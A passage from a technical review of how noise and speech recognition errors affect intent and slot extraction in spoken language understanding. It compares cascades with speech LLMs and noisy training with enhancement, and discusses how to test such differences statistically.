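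Under this definition, the toleration point depends partly on the number of test items. With four times as many, the margins would halve and the same model would appear to tolerate fewer errors. Requiring that the two margins not overlap is also stricter than an ordinary significance test, and it ignores that both scores come from the same dialogues.

A model can appear robust to noise because it performs poorly to begin with. In the dialogue-act task, models had to label each of 1,200 utterances from research meetings as a statement, a question or one of ten other types. The toleration points were high, but the curves were nearly flat and the margins wide. Accuracy was only 30–48%, against 60% for an earlier specialised system. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models were simply bad at the task, so noise could not lower their scores much.

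For summaries of long meetings, the toleration points lay between word error rates of 7% and 30%, typically near 20%. A language model judged the summaries in pairs, but it compared each model's seven summaries of a meeting only with one another. The seven shared a fixed total of 42 points, so the scores can't show whether one model's summaries were better than another's. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless write that GPT-4o-mini did better than the other models at low noise and worse at high noise. Its high score on clean transcripts means only that the judge preferred its summaries of those transcripts to the ones GPT-4o-mini wrote from noisy transcripts. The fixed total also helps explain why the areas under the four curves did not differ significantly.

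The question-answering scores allow a comparison of the models because the program checked 2,083 answers against correct ones. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 scored much higher than Mistral and Llama 3, which had to process long transcripts in pieces. GPT-4o-mini scored higher than Llama 3.1 when there were few word errors, but lower when there were many.

Shapira and colleagues then repaired one type of word at a time in the noisy transcripts. They divided the relative gain in the task score by the square root of the reduction in word errors, so a repair rates highly if it helps a lot while fixing few words. For question answering with GPT-4o-mini, the ratings were 0.31 for repairing names, 0.21 for nouns and 0.09 for verbs. In the summary task, repairing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs cut the word error rate from about 90% to about 40%. The judge much preferred the resulting summaries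 to those from unrepaired transcripts with a similar word error rate.

Shapira and colleagues did not test intents and slots, but their result for names is relevant because names of people, places and songs are common slot values.

### Why word errors alone don't predict slot errors

The word error rate gives every word the same weight, while a slot usually depends on one or two. Boros, Eckert and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech*, give two examples from a German train timetable service. Their system turned "I want to go to Berlin" into "I wonder go to Berlin", with two of six words wrong, and still got the destination right. In "No, to Bonn" it heard "Berlin" for "Bonn", with one of three words wrong, and lost the destination. Both transcripts have a word error rate of 33%. (The paper puts the second at 25%, which doesn't match its three words.)

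Boros and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between word accuracy and the accuracy of the extracted details over 10,114 real utterances. They varied only how thoroughly one recogniser searched for the best transcript, and its errors affected important and unimportant words about equally. Under those conditions, the word error rate is a good guide to how accurately the details are extracted.

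When the recogniser itself changes, word error rate can rise while slot and intent errors fall. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, replaced a general language model inside an ATIS recogniser with one based on the structure of flight requests. The word error rate rose from 8.2% to 12.0%, but slot errors fell from 11.6% to 9.8% and intent errors from 7.9% to 5.6%. The new recogniser wrote "the flights" for "that flies", which did not cause an understanding error. The old one turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", losing the airline's name. With a better-matched recogniser and a more thorough search, the advantage on slots shrank to 0.2 points.

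On noisy ATIS, the newer cascade and SpeechBERT, both without noisy training, each had a word error rate of 9.0%, but their slot scores were 90.1 and 81.7, respectively. The transcripts were equally good, so the difference must come from how each system extracts the slots.

Real speech recognition errors differ in many ways at once, so Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, made artificial ones. They took 210 voice assistant requests and changed one word at a time, choosing words with different roles. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, replacing "the" with "a" is a single substitution, and so is replacing "22" with "32". A language model turned each altered transcript into a function call. The table shows how many fewer calls were fully correct than with the original text.

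| Role of the changed word | Correct calls lost, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 | 20.0 to 31.9 |
| Number, time or date | 21.9 | 16.7 to 27.6 |
| Name | 17.1 | 12.4 to 22.4 |
| Word that signals the intent | 12.4 | 8.1 to 17.1 |
| Other slot value | 9.5 | 5.7 to 13.8 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 0.5 to 5.7 |
| Other unimportant word | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.8 |

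Wang, Su and Xiong also tried to predict which altered transcripts would make a correct call fail. They scored their predictor by the chance that it ranks a failure above a non-failure, where guessing gives 0.5. With the amount and type of change, the length of the request and the dataset as inputs, the predictor scored 0.62. Adding two measures of change in meaning raised the score to 0.70, and adding the role of the changed word raised it to 0.78.

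These edits show how sensitive the calls are to each error, but not how often noise causes it. A recogniser may often misrecognise surnames but rarely "not". On the benchmark audio itself, the word error rate did rank three recognisers correctly. Those with rates of 6.3%, 7.2% and 8.1% led to 74.9%, 73.2% and 71.9% correct calls, compared with 82.3% for the correct text.

An error rate that counts only names and other key terms predicts slot errors better. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, the share of these terms that a transcript doesn't reproduce in full. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents in three subject areas, accuracy in transcribing key entities correlated positively with the share of tasks completed in each area. In *Semantic Distance*, Kim, Arora and colleagues propose comparing the meaning of the two transcripts instead.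 No measure of the transcript can show whether a correct word was put in the wrong slot, so a noise test still has to score the slots themselves.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the requests that people might make, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For intent accuracy or exact match, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct requests and n is the number of requests. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Choi and colleagues report a score of 55% on 591 utterances for one model at 0 dB after a single training run. That score has a standard error of 2.0 points and a margin of error of 4.0 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 59%. Halving the margin takes four times as many utterances.

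The formula assumes the utterances are independent, which is often untrue. SLURP's 13,078 test recordings contain only 2,974 different sentences. If a system can't interpret a sentence, it will probably fail on every recording of it, so the real margin is wider than the 0.9 points the formula gives for a score of 55%.

F1 has no equally simple formula for a confidence interval, because its denominator depends on the system's output, so researchers use the bootstrap, the resampling method behind Goswami's intervals for reverberant speech. They repeatedly draw as many utterances as the test set contains, with repeats allowed, and recalculate F1 each time. The middle 95% of these scores form the confidence interval. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) adapts the method to dependent recordings by drawing whole blocks of utterances. For SLURP, a block could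 be all the recordings of one sentence or all those by one speaker. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) estimates the blocks from the data and uses them to calculate intervals for the difference between two systems.

### Comparing scores on the same utterances

Two systems aren't necessarily equally good just because their margins of error overlap. Suppose one system gets 325 of 591 noisy requests right (55%) and another gets 295 (50%). If each were tested on a separate set of requests, the margin on the 5-point difference would be 5.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. But in a noise test both systems normally receive the same recordings, so the comparison depends only on the requests that one system gets right and the other gets wrong.

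If only the first system is right on 60 requests and only the second is right on 30, the margin of error on the difference is 3.1 points, and the first system is clearly better. With counts of 140 and 110, the difference is still 30 requests, but the margin is 5.2 points and the result is uncertain. McNemar's test formalises this by calculating how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30. Readers can't run the test if a paper reports only the two systems' percentages.

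The same logic applies to the drop from clean to noisy speech. For each request, the researcher records whether the disturbance broke a correct answer or repaired a wrong one. Wang, Su and Xiong publish these counts for their one-word edits. Changing a number broke 51 calls and repaired 5, a difference that chance can't explain. Changing a function word broke 8 and repaired 2. If such changes were equally likely to break or repair a call, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, according to an exact McNemar test. The effect of function words is therefore less certain than the bootstrap interval in the table suggests.

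To show that one system is more robust than another, a researcher has to test the difference between their two drops. It isn't enough that one drop is significant and the other isn't, because the two drops may be almost equal. The bootstrap can test the difference if the program keeps each utterance's four results together, from both systems on clean and noisy speech. With many noise levels and systems, some differences will look significant by chance, so the threshold for each comparison has to be stricter. Wang, Su and Xiong use the Holm correction, which does this for a list of comparisons chosen in advance.

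### Repeated noise and repeated training

A confidence interval from a single noisy test set doesn't account for random variation in the noise. With another random seed, a door slam might fall on a different word. Running the test with several seeds shows how much the score varies, and averaging the scores reduces the effect of that variation.

Noisy copies of the same recording are not independent, however, because they contain the same request. Making five noisy copies of each of 591 recordings gives 2,955 files, and treating them as independent would wrongly shrink the margin of error at 55% from 4.0 to 1.8 points. If outcomes for copies of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the files give about as much precision as 985 independent ones, and the margin is 3.1 points. The noisy ATIS test set also has five copies of each recording, so any bootstrap on it should keep each recording's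 copies together.

Training also adds variation, because a model trained on the same data with different random seeds can score differently. Lai and colleagues averaged at least three runs but did not publish the spread between them. With three runs, the 95% margin of error on the average is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the runs. If that standard deviation were half a point, the margin would be about 1.2 points. The losses after noisy training, 0.92 points for the end-to-end model and 0.89 for the newer cascade, would then be indistinguishable.

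## Transcribing first or going straight from speech to meaning

A cascade must produce a single transcript before it extracts the meaning. If noise makes "heat" sound like "feet", the recogniser outputs one of the two words, and the text model usually receives no sign that the other was almost as likely. A direct system (here, an end-to-end model or a speech LLM) processes the audio and can in principle keep both possibilities open until it outputs the intent. Researchers disagree about how much this helps in noise, partly because they have tested different tasks and models.

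### The case for each design

*Towards End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Serdyuk, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes two weaknesses of cascades. The recogniser learns to reduce word errors, so a mistake in "the" counts as much as a mistake in the name of a city. The text program learns from correct transcripts, but in use it receives transcripts with mistakes. A direct system avoids both problems because its training penalises only wrong intents.

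*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* expresses the possible advantage as a formula, the "acoustic surplus":

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. I(A; Y) measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer, and I(T; Y) does the same for the transcript. The surplus, I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), can't be negative because the recogniser has only the audio to work from. For a clearly spoken question about the weather, it is close to zero because the words contain everything needed. Noise can increase it, since a recording transcribed as "Feet down" may still contain traces of "heat". But the formula describes an ideal listener, and a real direct model may extract less from the audio than a good recogniser does.

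A cascade's transcript preserves exact words, which matter for names and times. An engineer can also read it to find which part of the system failed, then replace only that part. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested spoken tool calls in English and six Indian languages. In the Indian languages other than Hindi, replacing Whisper's transcripts with correct ones improved argument filling by at least 24%. Switching to a recogniser built for Indian languages achieved roughly half of that improvement in most of them, with no change to the language model.

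The recogniser has also usually been trained on far more speech, because transcribed recordings are much more common than recordings labelled with intents and slots, of which SLURP has only 58 hours. OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3 on 1 million hours of audio with loosely matched transcripts and 4 million hours that an earlier Whisper model had transcribed. This argument is weaker against the newest speech LLMs, since the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 40 million hours of labelled data for its audio encoder.

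### Early direct models

Serdyuk and colleagues compared the two designs on spoken commands for virtual-reality devices. They had about 320 hours of recordings from more than 1,000 speakers, and tested on roughly 11,000 requests with 35 possible intents. For the noisy test, they convolved each recording with a measured room impulse response (RIR) with a reverberation time (RT60) of 0.2 to 1 second, then added background noise at 0 to 20 dB. They retrained the recogniser and the direct model on noisy speech, so the clean and noisy scores come from different versions of each system.

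| Intent accuracy | Clean | Noise and reverberation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text program with correct transcript | 84.0 | – | – |
| Cascade | 80.9 | 72.0 | 8.9 |
| Direct model | 74.1 | 64.9 | 9.2 |

The cascade was more accurate in both conditions, but the two designs lost almost the same amount of accuracy. Their losses differed by 0.3 points, or about 33 requests, and the error ratio was slightly better for the direct model. These results are not evidence that skipping the transcript made the system more robust.

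The recogniser's word error rate rose from 3.5% to 28.6%, but the cascade's intent accuracy fell by only 8.9 points. Most transcripts evidently still had enough correct words to identify the intent. The experiment can't show what happened to names or times, because the direct model did not produce slots.

The systems' different sizes also complicate the comparison. The direct model had 0.4 million parameters, while the cascade's neural networks had about 15 million and its recogniser also used a table of about 200 million word sequences. The direct model also had a harder input to learn from, because a command lasted 100 to 1,000 audio frames but was mostly under 20 words as text. The basic model passed on only its internal state at the ends of the recording and reached 71.3% on clean speech. Keeping the strongest signals from the whole recording, together with a technique that stabilises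 training, raised this to 74.1%.

Whether a direct model outperforms a cascade can also depend on the cascade's recogniser. In *Multimodal Audio-textual Architecture for Robust Spoken Language Understanding*, a direct model reached an intent F1 of 50.1 on SLURP's headset recordings. A cascade with the language model BERT scored 77.5 with Google's recogniser but only 30.9 with CMU Sphinx, an older open-source one.

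The researchers also averaged the predictions of the direct model and BERT. With Sphinx transcripts of the SNIPS smart-light commands, the combination scored 72.0, compared with 63.4 for the direct model and 53.4 for the cascade. On Fluent Speech Commands it scored 93.3, slightly less than the direct model's 95.2, so poor transcripts can also make the combination less accurate than a good direct model alone.

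Direct models were competitive in some noise tests by 2020, as the slot scores of Lai and colleagues on noisy ATIS showed.

### Speech LLMs and cascades in babble

The closest recent comparison for both intents and slots is by Choi and colleagues. They compare two speech LLMs, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, each with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and a Qwen2.5 text model of the same nominal size.

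Choi and colleagues adapted both designs by fine-tuning their language models only on written requests paired with the correct output. They left the speech encoder and adapter of the speech LLMs unchanged. At test time, audio replaces the written request in the prompt, which works only if the model has already been trained to process a spoken sentence much like its written form. This adaptation included no task recordings or added noise, so any robustness the two designs show comes from their earlier training.

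The tests used Fluent Speech Commands, SLURP and an in-house set of 591 smart-home commands, recorded in the quiet setting where the product operates. For the in-house commands, a system must choose one of 42 functions and fill in its arguments. The table gives the results for the larger models, rounded to one decimal place, and uses the strict version of slot F1.

| Score | System | Oracle transcript | Clean | 15 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 2.5 dB | 0 dB |
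|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands, exact match | Speech LLM | 100 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 95.3 | 87.8 | 79.1 | 65.8 |
| | Cascade | 100 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 82.9 | 74.4 | 60.2 |
| SLURP, intent accuracy | Speech LLM | 91.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 | 74.9 | 59.5 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| | Cascade | 91.2 | 82.0 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 26.1 |
| SLURP, slot F1 | Speech LLM | 83.2 | 65.1 | 60.5 | 54.5 | 42.3 | 32.6 | 22.4 |
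| | Cascade | 83.9 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 51.1 | 39.6 | 31.6 | 20.7 |
| In-house commands, exact match | Speech LLM | 94.4 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 55.3 |
| | Cascade | 93.9 | 89.7 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 62.1 | 44.8 |

The speech LLM is clearly better on intents. On SLURP, it leads by about 4 points on clean speech, 8.8 at 5 dB and 7.2 at 0 dB. On Fluent Speech Commands, its lead grows from 1.0 to 5.6 points.

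On slots, noise has the opposite effect. The speech LLM leads by 5.3 points on clean speech but by only 1.7 in babble at 0 dB, because it loses 42.7 points and the cascade loses 39.2. It still scores higher in loud babble only because it scored higher on clean speech. With the smaller models, the speech LLM is 1.7 points ahead on clean speech, but the cascade is ahead by 0.2 to 0.3 points at 5 dB and below.

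The largest gap, 10.5 points on the in-house commands at 0 dB, amounts to 62 requests. Even if the two systems succeeded on almost entirely different requests, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so chance in the choice of test requests can't explain the gap. The 0.5-point lead on clean speech amounts to three requests, too few to show a real difference.

A larger text model did not help the cascade in loud babble. At 0 dB, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters changed the cascade's in-house score from 44.7 to 44.8 and its SLURP intent accuracy from 26.2 to 26.1. The larger speech LLM gained 6.1 points on the in-house commands but only 0.8 on SLURP intents.

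The speech LLMs were also faster. On one graphics processor, the larger model took 0.88 seconds per SLURP request and the cascade took 1.11.

### How "rap" became "rock"

An example from Choi and colleagues shows where a transcript is useful. They tested the smaller models on the request to "hear some rap music" at 5 dB. The cascade only had to copy "rap" from a correct transcript, while the speech LLM wrote "rock".

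Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that speech LLMs can have difficulty matching a slot value to the exact word spoken. The language model probably guessed the genre. "Rap" and "rock" start with the same sound, and both are common genres, so a model that recognized only part of the word could have filled in the genre it rated more likely. The intent was easier to identify because "hear" and "music" also indicated it. Having the same speech LLM transcribe the recording would help to test this explanation. If it wrote "rap" in the transcript, the mistake would be in filling the slot rather than recognizing the word.

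An in-house example shows the reverse. Whisper transcribed "Turn off the screen brightness" as "turn off this room privately". The transcript no longer mentioned brightness, and the text model called a function that switches off privacy mode. The speech LLM correctly set the brightness to zero.

With the smaller models, both designs have nearly the same strict slot F1 in noise, but the cascade scores 0.7 to 2.5 points higher on SLU-F1, which gives partial credit for similar spelling. The cascade's wrong values therefore seem to be closer in spelling to the right ones, as one would expect from mishearings. Confusing "rock" with "rap" earns almost no partial credit because the two words have little spelling in common.

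Among the larger models, the speech LLM has the highest SLU-F1 at every noise level, but its published score at 2.5 dB looks doubtful and may be a misprint. The score falls from 52.86 at 5 dB to 47.66 at 2.5 dB, then to 31.21 at 0 dB, and no other system shows such a small drop followed by such a large one.

### Separating the cost of speech from the cost of noise

The oracle transcript makes it possible to split each system's errors into three parts: those that occur even with perfect text, those that appear when clean recordings replace the text, and those that appear when babble is added. The table gives this split for the larger models, calculated from unrounded scores.

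| Score | System | Short of 100 with oracle transcript | Lost on clean speech | Lost to babble at 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands, exact match | Speech LLM | 0.0 | 0.7 | 33.5 |
| | Cascade | 0.0 | 1.7 | 38.0 |
| SLURP, intent accuracy | Speech LLM | 8.4 | 5.6 | 52.7 |
| | Cascade | 8.8 | 9.2 | 55.8 |
| SLURP, slot F1 | Speech LLM | 16.8 | 18.1 | 42.7 |
| | Cascade | 16.1 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
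| In-house commands, exact match | Speech LLM | 5.6 | 4.2 | 34.9 |
| | Cascade | 6.1 | 4.2 | 44.8 |

With perfect text, the two designs score within 0.7 points of each other on every measure. Their language models are about equally good at the task, so the gaps between the designs in noisy conditions must come from how each one handles audio.

On SLURP slots, the speech LLM's F1 falls from 83.17 on text to 65.11 on clean recordings, and to 22.39 with babble at 0 dB. At 10 dB, where the noise is milder, babble lowers F1 by 10.6 points for the speech LLM and 8.8 for the cascade, less than the 18.1 and 24.0 points they lose between text and clean recordings. A developer whose users speak in moderate noise might therefore gain more by fixing slot errors on clean recordings than by making the system more robust to babble.

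Some of the clean loss probably comes from SLURP's distant recordings rather than from the difficulty of speech itself, and some may come from spelling. A recogniser that writes "7 am" where the reference has "seven am" can lose the slot under strict F1 even though it recognised the words correctly, unless the scoring program treats the two as equal.

Fluent Speech Commands shows almost the opposite pattern. Both systems score 100 with perfect text and lose less than 2 points on clean speech, so nearly all their errors at 0 dB come from the babble.

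### How far the babble result extends

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model family and trained each system once. They also used only one type of noise and added no reverberation. Another training run might reverse the small differences in slot results between the 3-billion-parameter systems. Retraining is less likely to erase the gaps of 5 to 10 points on whole commands at 0 dB, but those gaps could be different with fan noise or in an echoing kitchen.

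The two designs also have much in common. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the model's audio encoder started as a copy of Whisper large-v3, and its language model started as Qwen2.5. The Qwen team then trained the system further on large amounts of audio. The comparison is therefore unusually well matched, but the speech LLM may lead either because it doesn't have to reduce the speech to a single transcript or because the extra training made it better at recognizing speech. Researchers could separate these explanations by having Qwen2.5-Omni transcribe the noisy commands and passing its transcripts to the text model.

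*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* reports the opposite result in babble. At 0 dB, a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on classifying news by topic, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. Four speech LLMs lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on the sentiment and commonsense tasks.

Choi and colleagues used nearly the same cascade and took their babble from the same collection, yet their cascade lost 55.8 points of SLURP intent accuracy at the same nominal level. The tests must therefore differ greatly in difficulty. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* used clear synthetic voices and offered only two to five possible answers, while SLURP has short requests from real speakers and dozens of intents. The paper also tested different speech LLMs, including Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox but not Qwen2.5-Omni. Its result is good evidence that a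 cascade can be more robust for broad classification of clear speech. Its tasks have no slots, so they do not show which design better preserves a name or a time.

The same study questions whether speech LLMs bypass the transcript. It compared Ultravox with a cascade that uses the same language model. On news topics, their agreement was 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in 81% of these shared errors the transcript was correct. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matching cascade, between 0.54 and 0.85 on the three tasks.

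The study then removed the parts of Ultravox's internal signals that predict words. Topic accuracy fell from 82.9% to zero, whereas removing a random part of the same size left it at 78.9%. The study concludes that the model needs an internal version of the text. However, accuracy also fell to zero on the sentiment task, where guessing would get about half the answers right, so the model had apparently stopped giving usable answers. The researchers kept removing these signals while the model wrote its reply, which may have damaged its ability to write as well as its access to the spoken words.

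### Tool calls and slot values in other recent tests

A comparison of cascades and speech LLMs can depend a lot on skills other than hearing. Jain and colleagues report that, without added noise, cascades outperform speech LLMs on spoken tool calls, especially in filling arguments. On average in English, their three cascades filled 56.3% to 60.6% of arguments correctly. The speech LLM Kimi-Audio, with 7 billion parameters, reached 57.6%, slightly more than the cascade closest to it in size. The two cascades that beat it had text models of 27 and 70 billion parameters.

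Qwen2.5-Omni did far worse in the same test. It chose the right function 83% of the time but filled under 2% of the arguments correctly, mainly because it hardly ever wrote a call in the required format. After Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, it got 90% of their in-house calls entirely right on clean speech. Pahwa and colleagues compared models without such fine-tuning and found no consistent advantage for speech LLMs over strong cascades. Comparisons like theirs may therefore partly measure how much practice the models have had in writing tool calls.

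It is fairer to use the same model in every condition. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used speech synthesisers to read aloud 313 written customer-service conversations that require a tool call. Each model received the correct text, the audio, or a transcript from OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe. The score gives partial credit for text arguments with a similar meaning.

| Model | Correct text | Audio | Transcript |
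|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Gemini did slightly better with the transcript, and the other two models did slightly better with the audio. With 313 examples, one percentage point is about three conversations, so none of these differences is convincing.

Laskar and colleagues examined cases where a model made the correct tool call from text but not from audio. For Gemini, 57% of these failures had the right function and the right fields but a wrong value, and only 12% had the wrong function. For Qwen3-Omni, the shares were 40% and 16%. In another 26% to 37% of failures, depending on the model, the audio changed whether the model called a tool at all. Recognizing names and numbers more accurately would therefore fix many of the failures, but not all.

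Laskar and colleagues also added everyday noise from the DEMAND collection at 5 to 20 dB and found only a modest loss for Qwen3-Omni. The noise was not very challenging, since for one synthesiser Whisper's word error rate rose only from 3.4% on clean speech to 4.3% at 5 dB. They did not publish a comparison of the audio and transcript conditions under noise.

Tests on real recordings can show larger differences between the designs. Hacioglu, K E and Stolcke (2025), in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, trained systems to extract slots from scripted call-centre conversations, then tested them on real calls with different sound quality. They built a cascade and a speech LLM from the same parts, a small Whisper model and a language model with 1 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, a much larger model already trained on many audio tasks. The table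 shows slot F1 with credit for partial matches.

| System | Scripted calls | Real calls, familiar slots | Real calls, new slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model with correct transcript | 91.6 | 89.1 | 66.3 |
| Cascade | 78.7 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| Speech LLM from the same parts | 79.2 | 55.3 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 86.3 | 75.7 | 56.6 |

On scripted calls, the cascade and the speech LLM built from the same parts scored almost the same. On real calls with familiar slots, the text model lost only 2.5 points, so the wording was hardly harder. The cascade lost 14.4 points and the speech LLM lost 23.9, and most of that must come from the change in sound. Comparing the two systems only on scripted calls would have missed the 9-point difference on real calls.

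Qwen2-Audio lost only 10.6 points and beat the cascade on all three sets. Hacioglu and colleagues attribute this to its size and its extensive audio training, but their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. It still scored 13 points below the text model on real calls with familiar slots.

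## How noisy training data and noise removal change the results

DistilHuBERT, a small speech encoder, loses 45 points of intent accuracy when background noise covers the commands, while a version of the same size trained partly on noisy speech loses 12 points. Guimarães and colleagues tested both on the same recordings, so the difference comes from the training. The accuracy a model loses to noise therefore depends on its training data as well as the model itself.

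When a model has been trained only on clean speech, a noise test measures how it performs with disturbances that were absent from its training data. Matched training uses the same kinds and levels of disturbance as the test, and sometimes the same noise recordings. A model can also be trained on other noise, either different recordings of the same kinds of sound or kinds of sound that the test doesn't contain.

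With pretrained models such as Whisper these categories blur, because their earlier training already included many kinds of noise.

### Matched noise and a matched enhancer

Speech enhancement is an alternative to noisy training that tries to remove the noise before another system receives the audio. Ali, Brutti and Falavigna (2023), in *Improving the Intent Classification accuracy in Noisy Environment*, tested both methods on Fluent Speech Commands. They used eight kinds of noise from MS-SNSD, including a copy machine, a restaurant and a shutting door, and added one at random to each command at −20, −15, −5, 5, 15 or 20 dB. A small end-to-end model then classified each command as one of 31 intents.

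They enhanced the audio with Wave-U-Net, a neural network that takes a noisy waveform and outputs a cleaner one. The table shows intent accuracy in percent.

| Training data of the intent model | Clean test | Noisy test | Noisy test after enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.7 | 54.3 | 71.2 |
| Noisy | – | 70.9 | 74.4 |
| Enhanced | – | 54.9 | 74.8 |
| Clean and noisy | – | 67.8 | 74.2 |
| Enhanced and noisy | – | 69.1 | 74.8 |

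Compared with the clean-trained model, training on noisy data raised the score on noisy speech by 16.6 points, and enhancement raised it by 16.9. Using both raised it by 20.1, so they mostly fixed the same errors. Enhancement still added 3.5 points to the noise-trained model's score, or about 133 of the 3,793 test commands, which is too many to be due to chance. The last four scores in the right-hand column differ by at most 0.6 points, which means little.

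The test conditions were easy for the enhancer, though. As Ali and colleagues point out, they trained it on Fluent Speech Commands with the same kinds of noise as in the test. They mention eight noise files for eight kinds of noise, so the training and test commands probably contain excerpts from the same recordings. The phrases are also the same in training and testing. The result shows what enhancement can do when its designer knows the noise in advance, but a company selling a voice assistant doesn't know what noise there will be in its customers' homes.

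The paper doesn't report scores on clean speech for any model trained on noisy or enhanced speech, so readers can't calculate how much noise degrades those models or tell whether noisy training made them worse in a quiet room. This is possible, since noisy training lowered the slot score of Lai and colleagues' end-to-end model by about a point on clean SNIPS commands.

Each noisy score is also an average over six levels, from mild noise at 20 dB to overwhelming noise at −20 dB. Suppose one system scores 98, 97, 90, 30, 6 and 5% from the mildest level to the loudest, and another scores 90, 85, 65, 45, 25 and 16%. Both average 54.3%, but the first would be much better in an ordinary living room.

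A model that got 98.7% right at the four milder noise levels would still need about 27% at the two loudest, −15 and −20 dB, to average 74.8% across all six. That is far above the 3% expected from guessing at random among 31 intents. This may be because a door slam determines the average SNR of the whole clip but covers only part of the command.

Ali and colleagues suggest that their noise-trained model probably learned nothing useful from the loudest examples, and that enhancement helped by moving recordings into a range the model could handle. Separate scores for the six levels would test this.

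### Training on some distortions and testing on others

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested familiar and new noise separately in *Improving Distortion Robustness of Self-supervised Speech Processing Tasks with Domain Adaptation*. They left half of the Fluent Speech Commands training commands clean and distorted each of the others with MUSAN noise, Gaussian noise or reverberation, with additive noise at 10 to 20 dB. One test set had the same three distortions, and another had noise from FSD50K, a collection of 200 sound classes that was not used in training.

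All the models in the next table start from the speech encoder HuBERT. The first trained only on the clean half. The second also trained on the distorted half, with the correct intents for both. The third used the distorted commands without their intents.

| Training | Clean | Familiar distortions | New noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean half | 99.47 | 96.94 | 97.47 |
| Both halves, with all intents | 99.55 | 99.34 | 98.21 |
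| Both halves, distorted half without intents | 99.66 | 99.45 | 98.55 |

Training on labelled distorted speech cut the loss from 2.5 to 0.2 points on familiar distortions, but only from 2.0 to 1.3 points on new noise. Testing only on familiar distortions would have made the problem look almost solved. The model trained on distorted speech also had twice as many labelled commands as the other model, so some of its improvement may come from the extra commands rather than the distortion.

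The third model used domain adversarial training. A second classifier tries to identify the distortion from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to make that impossible while still supporting the correct intent. Each training step changes the encoder's parameters θ as follows:

θ ← θ − η × (∂L_intent/∂θ − λ × ∂L_distortion/∂θ)

L_intent is the error in predicting the intent, L_distortion is the second classifier's error, and η is the step size. Because of the minus sign before λ, each update changes the encoder in a way that tends to increase the second classifier's error. In this model λ was 0.001, so this term had a small weight. The encoder also had extra training on 100 hours of audiobook speech, three-quarters of it distorted. On new noise, the model beat the second one by 0.34 points, or 13 commands, which is weak evidence that it is better. Matching a model that had all the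 labels is the more useful result, because unlabelled noisy recordings are cheap to collect.

### Smaller models need the noise more

Distillation trains a small student model to reproduce the internal signals of a larger teacher. In a follow-up paper, *Improving Generalizability of Distilled Self-Supervised Speech Processing Models Under Distorted Settings* (2023), Huang, Fu and colleagues distilled HuBERT, which has 95 million parameters, into a model with 23 million. During distillation they could add MUSAN noise, Gaussian noise or noise from the WHAM! collection, as well as reverberation, a change of pitch or the removal of a frequency band. They kept FSD50K and noise from the Deep Noise Suppression (DNS) Challenge for testing, and combined the DNS noise with reverberation. They trained the intent classifier only on clean commands.

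| Encoder | Clean | Training distortions | FSD50K noise | DNS noise with reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 98.34 | 89.09 | 91.93 | 74.11 |
| HuBERT with extra training on distorted speech | 98.37 | 96.20 | 96.78 | 85.00 |
| DistilHuBERT | 94.99 | 70.29 | 72.50 | 48.30 |
| DistilHuBERT, same distorted copy for teacher and student | 94.62 | 75.40 | 80.33 | 57.92 |
| DistilHuBERT, different distorted copies | 95.91 | 90.72 | 90.77 | 73.87 |
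| DistilHuBERT, different copies and a noise-trained teacher | 96.57 | 92.25 | 92.67 | 78.41 |

The plain student is 3 points behind its teacher on clean speech and 26 points behind on the DNS test. Noisy distillation removes most of that gap without lowering the clean score. The last model loses only 4 points each on the training distortions and FSD50K, so what it learned carried over to new noise recordings. It still loses 18 points on the DNS test, even though its training included combinations of noise and reverberation.

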